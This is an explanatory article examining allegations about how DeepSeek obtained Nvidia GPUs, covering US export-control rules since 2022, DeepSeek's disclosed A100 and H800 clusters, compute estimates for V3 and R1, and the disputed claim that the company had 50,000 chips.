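# How DeepSeek obtained Nvidia chips for its models: the allegations, the inquiries and the evidence

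## The chips, the export rules and DeepSeek

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, that trains large language models and publishes them for anyone to download. Since January 2025, US officials, rival companies and reporters have alleged that DeepSeek trained its models on chips that the American company Nvidia makes and the United States bars from China. Some allege smuggling, and others say DeepSeek used computers in third countries over a network. US law treated the two very differently until late 2026.

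Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023. He had earlier co-founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to choose its trades, and High-Flyer paid for DeepSeek's computers. The fund was buying Nvidia chips for its own research before the US government restricted their export, so some of the hardware DeepSeek has used is older than both the company and the controls.

Three models are in dispute. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, R1 on 20 January 2025 and V4 in April 2026. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further to reason at length before answering, so any chips used for V3 also count towards R1. R1 caused the first alarm in Washington. It rivalled American models, and DeepSeek said it had trained on the H800, a chip less powerful than Nvidia's most advanced ones, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The United States and Singapore Signal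 More Robust Export Control Enforcement*. This meant that the export controls had either failed to hold back a Chinese competitor or been evaded.

### The chips

The chips at issue are all GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel. To train a large model, a company spreads the work over thousands of them. Each chip processes part of the data or holds part of the model, and the chips constantly exchange results to stay in sync. A chip's value for training therefore depends on both how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. US officials have used both speeds to decide what Nvidia may sell.

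The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export rules, scores chips by "total processing performance", or TPP. For the chips discussed here the formula comes to

TPP = speed in trillions of operations per second × bits in each number.

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. On 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast, but the multiplier falls from 16 to 8, so the score stays the same.

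The table gives peak 16-bit speeds for the server version of each chip. Bandwidth is the total in both directions over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs in the same server. The A100 belongs to an older generation, Ampere. The H100, H800, H20 and H200 are Hopper chips, and the B200 represents Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB per second) | Nvidia could sell it to China | Nvidia could not |
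|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | about 5,000 | 600 | 2020 to August 2022 | From August 2022 |
| H100 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | No period of open sale | From August 2022, before volume shipments began |
| H800 | 989 | about 15,800 | 400 | Early 2023 to October 2023 | From October 2023 |
| H20 | 148 | about 2,400 | 900 | Early 2024 to 9 April 2025; under licence from August 2025 | Without a licence, from 9 April 2025 |
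| H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 900 | Under case-by-case licences from 2026 | From launch until January 2026 |
| Blackwell (B200) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | Never | From launch |

The H800 calculates exactly as fast as the H100 in the number formats that AI training uses. Nvidia mainly slowed the link between chips, from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second, so the same data takes 2.25 times as long to transfer. It also cut the chip's 64-bit arithmetic speed, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for AI training.

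How much the slower links delay training depends on how long the chips spend waiting for each other. Suppose an H100 cluster spends a tenth of every training step waiting on those links. On H800s the step would take 0.9 + 0.1 × 2.25 = 1.125 times as long, or an eighth longer. Engineers can shrink that delay by having the chips calculate while data is still moving. Whether DeepSeek used H800s or H100s therefore makes little difference to the amount of computing involved, but a large difference legally.

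For the H20, Nvidia instead kept generous memory and full-speed links between chips, but cut computing power so far that it would take nearly seven H20s to match one H100. The H20 is better suited to running a finished model, which is often limited by memory, than to training a new one.

### The export rules since 2022

American officials have tightened these rules to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, which has both military and civilian uses. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, long objected that the controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American firms out of the market, as Fortune (2025) reported.

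Nvidia received the first restriction in August 2022, and it covered the A100 and H100, according to a longform.social summary of the company's annual report. In October 2022 BIS turned it into a general rule. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it scored at least 4,800 on the measure later named TPP and could also exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more. BIS would refuse these licences by default. The A100 scored just over 4,800 and could exchange data at exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

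The rules restricted only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could make a lawful product by changing one. It kept the H100's computing speed, slowed the links to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the H800. For several months in 2023, Chinese companies could openly buy this chip, which had three times the computing speed of the A100, although the rules barred the A100.

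BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by dropping the bandwidth condition, so that any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also added a second test, based on performance per area of silicon, to catch smaller chips. The H800 immediately required a licence. The Blackwell chips, which Nvidia announced in 2024, were over the limit from the start. Nvidia responded to the new rules with the H20, which has a TPP of about half the threshold.

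On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China would also require a licence. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and took a $4.5 billion charge for excess stock and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025). Nvidia later told its shareholders that the government had granted some H20 licences in August 2025.

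The US then moved to allow more sales. On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff describes in *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The formal terms took effect on 15 January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is below both limits, but the B200 far exceeds the TPP limit.

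Under these conditions, an exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and may send China at most half as many units of a product as it ships for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of each shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users in China and several other countries. BIS also kept its presumption of refusal for Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a firm in Hangzhou could not easily buy the chips through a subsidiary in Singapore.

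The government granted the first licences in February 2026, for small amounts and specific customers. It required the chips to pass through the United States for inspection, which exposed them to a 25% import tariff. Nvidia reported no revenue under the H200 programme and no shipments of Hopper data-centre chips to China for the quarter that ended on 26 April 2026. DeepSeek released V4 that April, so it cannot have trained the model on licensed H200s. Any H200s already in Chinese data centres that spring had arrived by some other route.

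On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese internet companies ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) put each company's US-licensed allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in its third quarter, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, discussed the sales with analysts on 17 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

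In January 2025, days before the Biden administration ended, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but BIS formally withdrew most of it only on 19 November 2026, in a new rule described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. BIS gave the risk of diversion as its reason. The requirement came too late to affect any of the three DeepSeek models. While the company was training them, a seller could generally ship Nvidia's best chips to a non-Chinese customer in Singapore or Malaysia without a US licence.

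### Four ways to get the use of a chip

A Chinese company can have Nvidia computing power for several quite different reasons, and public argument about DeepSeek has often run them together.

DeepSeek may have bought the chips before they were banned, as with an A100 that reached China in 2021 or an H800 delivered in the summer of 2023. The export rules do not make such a purchase unlawful retroactively, and the owner may keep training models on the chip for as long as it works. Selling it to another company in China could violate the rules, because US law also covers transfers within a country. A photograph of H800s in a DeepSeek server room, if one existed, would not be evidence of a violation without a delivery date.

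Nvidia may also have designed the chip to stay within the limits, as it did with the H800 and later the H20. Such a chip can be sold without a licence only until BIS changes the limits or tells the company that it needs one. Both chips were later restricted. For example, a seller could legally ship an H800 to China without a licence in September 2023, but no longer could that December.

Diversion means taking goods sold to a permitted buyer or country and passing them to one that is barred from having them. The export rules prohibit this whether the chip leaves the United States with a false destination declared, is sent on from a third country or changes hands inside one. They also forbid anyone to buy or use a chip knowing that it was exported unlawfully. Knowledge is difficult to prove because a distributor, a server maker and a shipping agent may all handle the goods before they reach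 China. Proof that a chip ended up there does not show which of them lied, or what the final user knew.

The last route is to rent GPUs abroad. Engineers in China can send their work over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, for example, that owns the chips. Until November 2026 the export rules did not bar this. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and confirmed that view in 2014. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, summed up the position as "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it" in an article that China Money Network carried on 10 November 2026.

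That was out of date nine days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre providing Chinese-owned companies with computing power above a set threshold, roughly 760 H200s or 330 B200s. According to the agency's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim was to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. Morrison Foerster consider the agency's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements contestable.

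Megaspeed International, a Singapore firm, supplies computing power to Chinese customers from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and US authorities have also investigated it on suspicion that Nvidia chips went on to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). For 17 years, BIS had treated remote use of a machine in a country such as Malaysia as outside its rules, but moving the same machine to China without a licence was an offence.

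For DeepSeek, this matters most with Blackwell chips. Nvidia has never been free to sell them to China, so DeepSeek cannot have bought them before a ban or bought a version designed to comply with the export rules. If it trained V4 on Blackwell chips, it either rented them abroad or used chips that someone had brought into China illegally. An investigator would have to find out where the machines were to tell which.

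## What DeepSeek disclosed about its hardware, 2021 to 2025

DeepSeek described two computer clusters in four technical papers published between August 2024 and September 2025. The larger one dates from 2021 and uses A100s. DeepSeek says it trained V3 and R1 on the smaller one, which uses H800s. The papers do not give a purchase date or supplier for the H800s, or the total number of chips the company could use.

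### The A100 cluster

*Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Liang and other DeepSeek staff, reports that the older cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, has 10,000 A100s in about 1,250 servers. It dates the construction to 2021, a year before the US restricted the A100 and two years before DeepSeek existed, so High-Flyer presumably bought the chips.

The engineers were mainly planning for models with fewer than a billion parameters (the weights that training adjusts), so they economised. They bought the version of the A100 that plugs into an ordinary server slot instead of the one in Nvidia's DGX machines. Their servers reached about 83% of a DGX server's speed at 60% of the price. Each had one network card for its eight chips, while a DGX server has nine. When large language models became important, the engineers added NVLink bridges between pairs of chips.

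This cluster's 10,000 A100s have a combined theoretical 16-bit peak of about 3.1 million trillion operations a second, against 2.0 million trillion for the 2,048 H800s DeepSeek used for V3. But each H800 server has 16 times the network capacity for exchanging training data with other servers, and V3's design requires a lot of this traffic. The A100 also lacks circuits for the 8-bit number format DeepSeek used for most of V3's arithmetic. So although the A100s were useful for research and smaller models, they were poorly suited to V3.

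### V3 and the $5.6 million

DeepSeek published its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* in December 2024, a few weeks before the first public allegations about its chips. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). Most of its layers contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to only eight of them, plus one that handles every token. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s, eight to a server.

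Nearly all the work was pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The table gives DeepSeek's figures for V3 and those it later published for R1.

| Stage | H800 GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer inputs | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
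| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total, on top of V3** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The widely quoted $5.6 million is the total training cost DeepSeek gave for V3. DeepSeek multiplied the GPU hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, so the figure is the cost of renting H800s for the duration of one successful training run, not what DeepSeek paid for its cluster. DeepSeek wrote that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a design to measure its effect.) The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of running the finished model for users.

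The omitted experiments include a test of 8-bit training, one of many design decisions in V3. Before using the method for V3, DeepSeek tried it on two smaller models, each for about a trillion tokens, and compared the results with 16-bit training. The larger model resembled V3's predecessor, V2. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper on the hardware behind the model, reports that V2 needs 155 billion operations per token and V3 needs 250 billion. Training the larger test model once in each format would therefore have taken about a twelfth as many operations as V3's whole pre-training.

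V3 was also trained on answers from an early model in the R1 series. The 5,000 hours of post-training seem far too few to include training that model.

DeepSeek stated what the $5.6 million covered, so none of this makes the figure false. But it doesn't disprove the January 2025 claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, because the company could have trained V3 on 2,048 and had many thousands more for research and for serving users.

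### What DeepSeek added about R1 in September 2025

DeepSeek released R1 without saying what it had cost to train. It disclosed the figure on 17 September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement. A revised version of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), also contains the details.

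DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The company first trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason only in this way, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. It then trained R1 on the same 512 chips for about 80 hours. Multiplying chips by hours gives 101,376 and 40,960 chip-hours, which match the rounded figures in the table.

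The GPU hours for R1 can only be checked roughly, because the chips spend much of their time generating answers, whose length varies. R1-Zero went through 10,400 training steps with 512 answers in each, or 5.3 million answers. Its 101,000 GPU hours work out to about 69 seconds of one chip's time per answer, which is believable because a chip normally works on many answers at once.

The $294,000 is even easier to misread than the $5.6 million because it excludes the cost of training V3's base model, on which R1 is built. That base model took about 95% of the GPU hours behind R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* described the $294,000 as coming on top of roughly $6 million.

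DeepSeek also disclosed for the first time that it had used A100s to prepare for R1, in experiments with a model of 30 billion parameters. An and colleagues, writing under DeepSeek's name, had described the company's 10,000 A100s 13 months earlier, so CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, a Reuters story, was not quite right to call this the company's first acknowledgement that it owned A100s. If the A100s used for R1 came from the 2021 cluster, using them was lawful.

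### Are the V3 hours plausible?

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted DeepSeek could have trained V3 in so few hours. Outsiders can test whether this was possible, because the amount of computation in pre-training depends mostly on the size of the model and the amount of text.

For each token, the chips perform about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. They perform about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Hence the usual rule of thumb:

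training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For V3 this is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.29 × 10^24 operations.

DeepSeek reported 2.664 million GPU hours of pre-training, which is 9.59 billion GPU seconds. Dividing the operations by the seconds gives the average speed of each chip:

(3.29 × 10^24) ÷ (9.59 × 10^9) ≈ 343 trillion operations a second

The H800's 16-bit peak is 989 trillion operations per second, so the chips ran at about 35% of peak. That is unremarkable. No large training run gets near the peak, because chips lose time waiting for data and for each other. A result above 100% would have proved the reported hours false, and one above about 60% would have been suspicious.

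DeepSeek's figures are also consistent with the timeline. Spread over 2,048 chips, 2.664 million chip-hours come to 1,301 hours each, or 54 days, which fits DeepSeek's statement that pre-training took less than two months. V3's training text runs up to July 2024 and the model came out in late December, so there was time for a run of that length.

Much of the doubt came from comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar quality from the American company Meta. Training Llama took 30.84 million GPU hours on H100s, more than 11 times as many as V3's pre-training. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, about 15.6 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 341 trillion operations a second for each of Meta's chips, almost exactly DeepSeek's rate. DeepSeek needed fewer hours mainly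 because its model does less work per token. If anything, its chips should have been faster than Meta's, since DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which Hopper chips process at twice the speed of 16-bit numbers.

DeepSeek's papers are also consistent with each other. For most of its training, V3 processed 15,360 sequences of about 4,096 tokens in each step, according to the technical report. Five months later, Zhao and colleagues reported that a step took 19.926 seconds. That works out to 272.8 billion tokens a day, the rate Zhao and colleagues list, and at that rate 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days.

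They also counted the operations that compare tokens with one another, which the rule of thumb leaves out, and calculated that the chips averaged 385 trillion operations a second, or 39% of the peak. This agreement makes a careless or invented number less likely, but the same company supplied all the figures.

DeepSeek seems to have calculated the pre-training hours rather than read them from a log. The total is exactly 14.8 trillion tokens multiplied by DeepSeek's rounded figure of 180,000 GPU hours per trillion. It may therefore leave out time lost to faults and restarts, though that time would have to be very large to change the overall conclusion.

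### Why the hours do not identify the chip

If the reported hours are right, the same calculation rules out the A100 and the H20. Training V3 in that time required 343 trillion operations a second from each chip. Even at perfect efficiency, an A100 can perform only 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and an H20 only 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers or about twice that on 8-bit ones.

The H800 is fast enough, but so are the H100 and H200, which have the same peak speed and would also have run at 35% of it. The H800 differs in having slower links, which the formula does not include. Slow links could lower the share of the peak achieved, but so could a network fault or poorly written software, and 35% is ordinary for any of the three chips.

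A total in GPU hours does not show how many chips were used, because 4,096 chips running for 27 days produce the same total as 2,048 chips running for 54 days.

Finally, the calculation depends on figures DeepSeek chose to report. Outsiders can confirm the 37 billion active parameters because DeepSeek published the model, but they cannot check the number of tokens or hours. The calculation shows that V3 was not too good to have been trained on 2,048 H800s, as some argued, and so did not need a larger hidden cluster. It does not show whether DeepSeek had one.

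### Design choices for slow links

V3's engineering is better evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. A company training on them would have had to work around their slow links, and DeepSeek described in detail how it did so.

The experts cause most of the traffic between chips. DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers. A token's eight experts may be on several servers, so its data has to travel to them and back in 58 of the model's 61 layers. Without optimization, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

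The data travels over two kinds of link. Inside a server it uses NVLink, which on the H800 carries 200 gigabytes a second in each direction (Nvidia quotes 400, the total for both directions). DeepSeek used about 160 of the 200. Between servers the data travels over InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, at 50 gigabytes a second per chip.

DeepSeek made four main choices to keep this traffic from slowing the training:

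- **It limited each token to four servers.** V3 may choose any eight experts as long as they are in no more than four servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once for each server, and NVLink then passes it on to the right chips inside. In the worst case, this halves the InfiniBand traffic.
- **It set aside part of every chip for communication.** An H800 has 132 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that do the calculating. DeepSeek used 20 of them, or 15%, to move data between the two kinds of link.
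- **It overlapped communication with calculation.** Its scheduling method, DualPipe, has the chips calculate on one batch of data while another is in transit, which hides most of the delay.
- **It avoided tensor parallelism in training.** This common technique splits the calculations within a layer among several chips, which must then combine their partial results again and again over NVLink.

Zhao and colleagues present these choices as responses to the H800's limits. That is only partly convincing, because the first three would also make sense on H100s. The four-server limit reduces InfiniBand traffic, and InfiniBand is equally fast in a typical H100 cluster. Keeping traffic inside the server helps even more on an H100, where NVLink is about nine times as fast as InfiniBand, compared with four times on an H800. An H100 of the same type also has 132 SMs, and some of them would have to do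 the same forwarding. Overlapping communication with calculation helps on any cluster.

Zhao and colleagues also write that each server has eight fast InfiniBand cards to make up for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's own H100 servers have eight such cards too.

The decision to avoid tensor parallelism is more informative, because the technique depends on the link that Nvidia had slowed. But tensor parallelism takes time on every chip, so engineers with H100s may also avoid it if the model fits in memory without it.

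The most specific clue is a calculation in the technical report that uses the link speeds of an H800. DeepSeek worked out that a token could use an average of 3.2 experts in each server before NVLink became the bottleneck. That number is the ratio of the two link speeds, 160 divided by 50. If an H100 cluster used the same share of its NVLink capacity, its NVLink speed would be about 360 gigabytes a second and the result would be about seven experts.

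### How strong this evidence is

Inventing such details would have taken effort, and DeepSeek had less reason to do so in December 2024 than a month later, when the accusations began. The company has also released the code for DualPipe and its communication system, so other engineers can test whether the methods work as described. DeepSeek therefore probably had a working H800 cluster and built V3's training software around it.

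Software designed for the H800's slow links is much weaker evidence that DeepSeek used no other chips, because it also runs on chips with fast links. A company with 2,048 H800s and a few thousand H100s might well write its code for the slower chip and use it on both. Its papers could then describe the H800 cluster accurately and leave out the rest. Peer review would be unlikely to reveal the omission, because reviewers read the manuscript and do not inspect the hardware.

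The network DeepSeek designed for V3 could connect up to 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that the company installed just over two thousand "due to policy and regulatory constraints". In a 2024 interview quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Liang said that money was not the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Both remarks are consistent with a company that was short of chips and obeyed the rules, but also with one that wanted to look that way, and the remark about the network dates from May 2025, after the allegations. That remark also concerns a single cluster, and DeepSeek never says in the papers that it had no others.

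Some support has come from outside DeepSeek. Nvidia's records from 2024, later described in a congressman's letter, show that Nvidia treated DeepSeek as an ordinary customer when giving it technical help, according to a news report on LexisNexis.

Even if DeepSeek trained V3 entirely on H800s, their legality depends on whether all 2,048 reached China before the October 2023 ban. American officials had not expected Chinese companies to get such a good chip. They thought the October 2022 rules would limit those companies to the V100, a chip from 2017, according to Allen's *Written Testimony* to the House science committee.

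## January 2025: the claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia chips

DeepSeek's papers account for about 12,000 Nvidia chips (10,000 A100s and 2,048 H800s). In January 2025, American executives and analysts said the company had 50,000. They disagreed about which chips these were. The difference matters because Nvidia could legally sell the H800 and the H20 to China for a time, but never the H100. Most versions of the 50,000 figure with a known origin trace back to SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry.

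### From Hopper chips to H100s

Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, gave the 50,000 figure two months before it became news. In November 2024, shortly after DeepSeek showed a preview of R1, he wrote on X, without citing a source, that the company had "over 50k Hopper GPUs" and that people should stop acting as if it had only its A100 cluster. DeepSeek had not yet released V3, so Patel was not reacting to that model's low reported cost.

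Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, brought the number to a mass audience on 23 January 2025, three days after the release of R1. He told CNBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos that Chinese labs had more H100s than people thought, and that "my understanding is that DeepSeek has about fifty thousand H100s". He said DeepSeek could not talk about them because of the US export controls. Zafar quotes this part of the interview at length in *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*, and Wang cites no document, witness or method of counting in it. On 27 January Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview but added no evidence (Fortune, 2025).

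Wang may have been right, but he was not a neutral source. His company, Scale AI, supplied training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025). These companies' spending would look wasteful if DeepSeek had matched their models with a small fraction of their chips, whereas a hidden stock of H100s would explain DeepSeek's results.

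Patel had written "Hopper" and Wang said "H100". In Germany, heise's *DeepSeek* suggested that Wang had confused the two. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, admitted to the same mistake in a footnote to his 29 January essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He had spoken of 50,000 H100s in interviews, and explained that he had assumed the reports meant the H100 because it is by far the best-known Hopper chip. Wang may have made the same assumption, although he could also have had a source of his own. If he did mean Hopper chips in general, his explanation for DeepSeek's silence is much weaker, because the company could have talked freely about H20s.

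The claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s spread faster than the correction. TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO* did not name Wang or his company in the headline, so a hurried reader could think DeepSeek's own chief executive had admitted it. The article also stated as fact that DeepSeek was training on H100s and H200s. Sherwood News' *The trillion-dollar mystery surrounding DeepSeek's Nvidia GPUs* (2025) more cautiously described most of the suspicion as speculation and noted that, although smugglers had reportedly taken H100s into China, there was no evidence that DeepSeek had obtained any that way.

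### What SemiAnalysis counted

SemiAnalysis published its own account, *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), on 31 January. *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek could use about 50,000 Hopper GPUs, and objected that others had misreported these as 50,000 H100s. It put the stock at about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with orders for many more H20s. According to heise, the full estimate included 30,000 H20s, and the A100s from 2021 brought the total to 60,000 chips.

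The table converts the Hopper part of the estimate into H100s by comparing peak 16-bit speeds.

| Chip | Estimated number | Equivalent in H100s | Could Nvidia have sold it to China without a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | No |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Yes, until October 2023 |
| H20 | 30,000, at least some still on order | about 4,500 | Yes, until 9 April 2025 |
| **All Hopper chips** | **50,000** | **about 24,500** | |

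So even if SemiAnalysis was exactly right, DeepSeek had about half the computing power that Wang's version implied, and four-fifths of its chips were types that Nvidia had been allowed to sell in China. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the RAND Corporation, told Reuters that at least a dozen major Chinese supercomputers also had significant numbers of Nvidia chips that were legal to buy at the time, according to The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*.

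The remaining 10,000 chips in the estimate are H100s, which heise reported as coming from the grey market. This is the only part of the estimate that implies a breach of the export rules, and whether there was one depends on where the chips were. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access" to the chips, and that the fleet was spread over several places and shared with High-Flyer. If some of the H100s were in a rented data centre in Malaysia, for example, DeepSeek could have used them lawfully at the time. But they also wrote that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centres, which makes rental a less likely explanation for all 10,000.

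SemiAnalysis did not publicly show how it arrived at the count. It referred readers to its Accelerator Model, a separate and more detailed analysis. The article does report that DeepSeek boasted in job advertisements of access to tens of thousands of GPUs without usage limits. This is weak support for 50,000, since recruiters exaggerate and DeepSeek's papers already account for 12,000.

The firm's spending estimates don't add much support either. It estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. Divided among 60,000 chips, $1.6 billion is about $27,000 each, including a share of the server. That price is believable, but SemiAnalysis seems to have calculated the total from the number of chips, in which case the total cannot confirm that number. Patel had been more cautious on 28 January, when he told the Financial Times that DeepSeek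 had spent "well over $500 million on GPUs" in its history, according to Slashdot's *DeepSeek Has Spent Over $500 Million on Nvidia Chips*.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought V3's design only made sense for a company limited to H800s, which would count against the claim that DeepSeek had H100s. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), he wrote that with H100s, DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster and spent less effort working around slow links. He overstated the case, since most of V3's design choices would also have suited H100s, and any H100s DeepSeek had could have been doing other work.

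### A stock of chips and a training run

The 2,048 GPUs that DeepSeek reported were only those that trained V3, so the figure did not conflict with SemiAnalysis's estimate that the company had 50,000 Nvidia chips. Many reports nevertheless treated the estimate as a refutation of DeepSeek's paper. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed*, for example, set it against the company's "claims" of 2,048 GPUs and $6 million.

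AI companies normally use a small part of their hardware for any one model. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, Patel gave the example of Meta, which disclosed that it had bought more than 400,000 GPUs and then trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, or about 4% of that total. As it happens, 2,048 is also about 4% of 50,000. Companies use the rest of their chips to run finished models for users, test new ideas and train other models, and High-Flyer also used some for trading.

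The two numbers are therefore compatible, but V3 is not evidence that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips. On the same podcast, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert said that developers of a notable new model typically use two to four times as much computing power for experiments as for the final run. V3's full training took 2.8 million GPU hours, so by that rule the experiments would have taken another 5.6 to 11.2 million. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s can supply almost 18 million GPU hours a year, so the company could have done both the experiments and the final run on that cluster in six to nine months, without using its A100s.

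If DeepSeek had owned the 20,000 H100s and H800s in the SemiAnalysis estimate, those chips could in principle have supplied V3's GPU hours in six days. DeepSeek reported spending almost two months on pre-training alone. It may not have had that many chips, or most of them may have been in use or elsewhere. A company may also choose a small cluster because it is easier to keep running.

Patel also said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that DeepSeek had bought the 2,000 or so H800s in "late 2023". He was showing how long the research had taken, but the date leaves open whether the chips arrived before or after the October 2023 ban. Sherwood News and Amodei both assumed that DeepSeek had bought them before it.

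### Amodei's argument for tighter controls

Anthropic makes the Claude models, which compete with DeepSeek's, and Amodei had argued for stronger chip controls a few weeks before his essay. In the essay, he used the claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips to dispute many people's view that R1 proved the controls had failed, though he warned that "we can't be certain it is true".

Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of about four each year. He also judged that matching the leading American models would take about twice as much computing as matching V3, so it would be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much to train as a year-old American model. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained nine to twelve months earlier. If the sum was $40 million, for instance, an eighth of it would be $5 million, close to the $5.6 million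 that DeepSeek reported for V3. Amodei accepted DeepSeek's figure for the sake of argument and praised the engineering behind it.

He wrote that 50,000 Hopper chips would cost around $1 billion, and that the largest American AI companies had only two or three times as many. He concluded that DeepSeek was not much shorter of hardware than they were, and that scarcity was not the main reason for its innovations. He thought the controls were meant to stop China from getting the millions of chips he expected the most powerful AI systems to need in 2026 or 2027, not to keep out a few tens of thousands. He argued that $1 billion of trade can be hidden, but that hiding $10 billion or $100 billion is much harder.

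He saw the mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since a company that could smuggle freely would have bought only H100s. He thought the H800s had probably arrived before the ban, and that the H20s were legal but should be banned. He thought any H100s "must have been smuggled", but he overlooked the possibility that DeepSeek rented them abroad.

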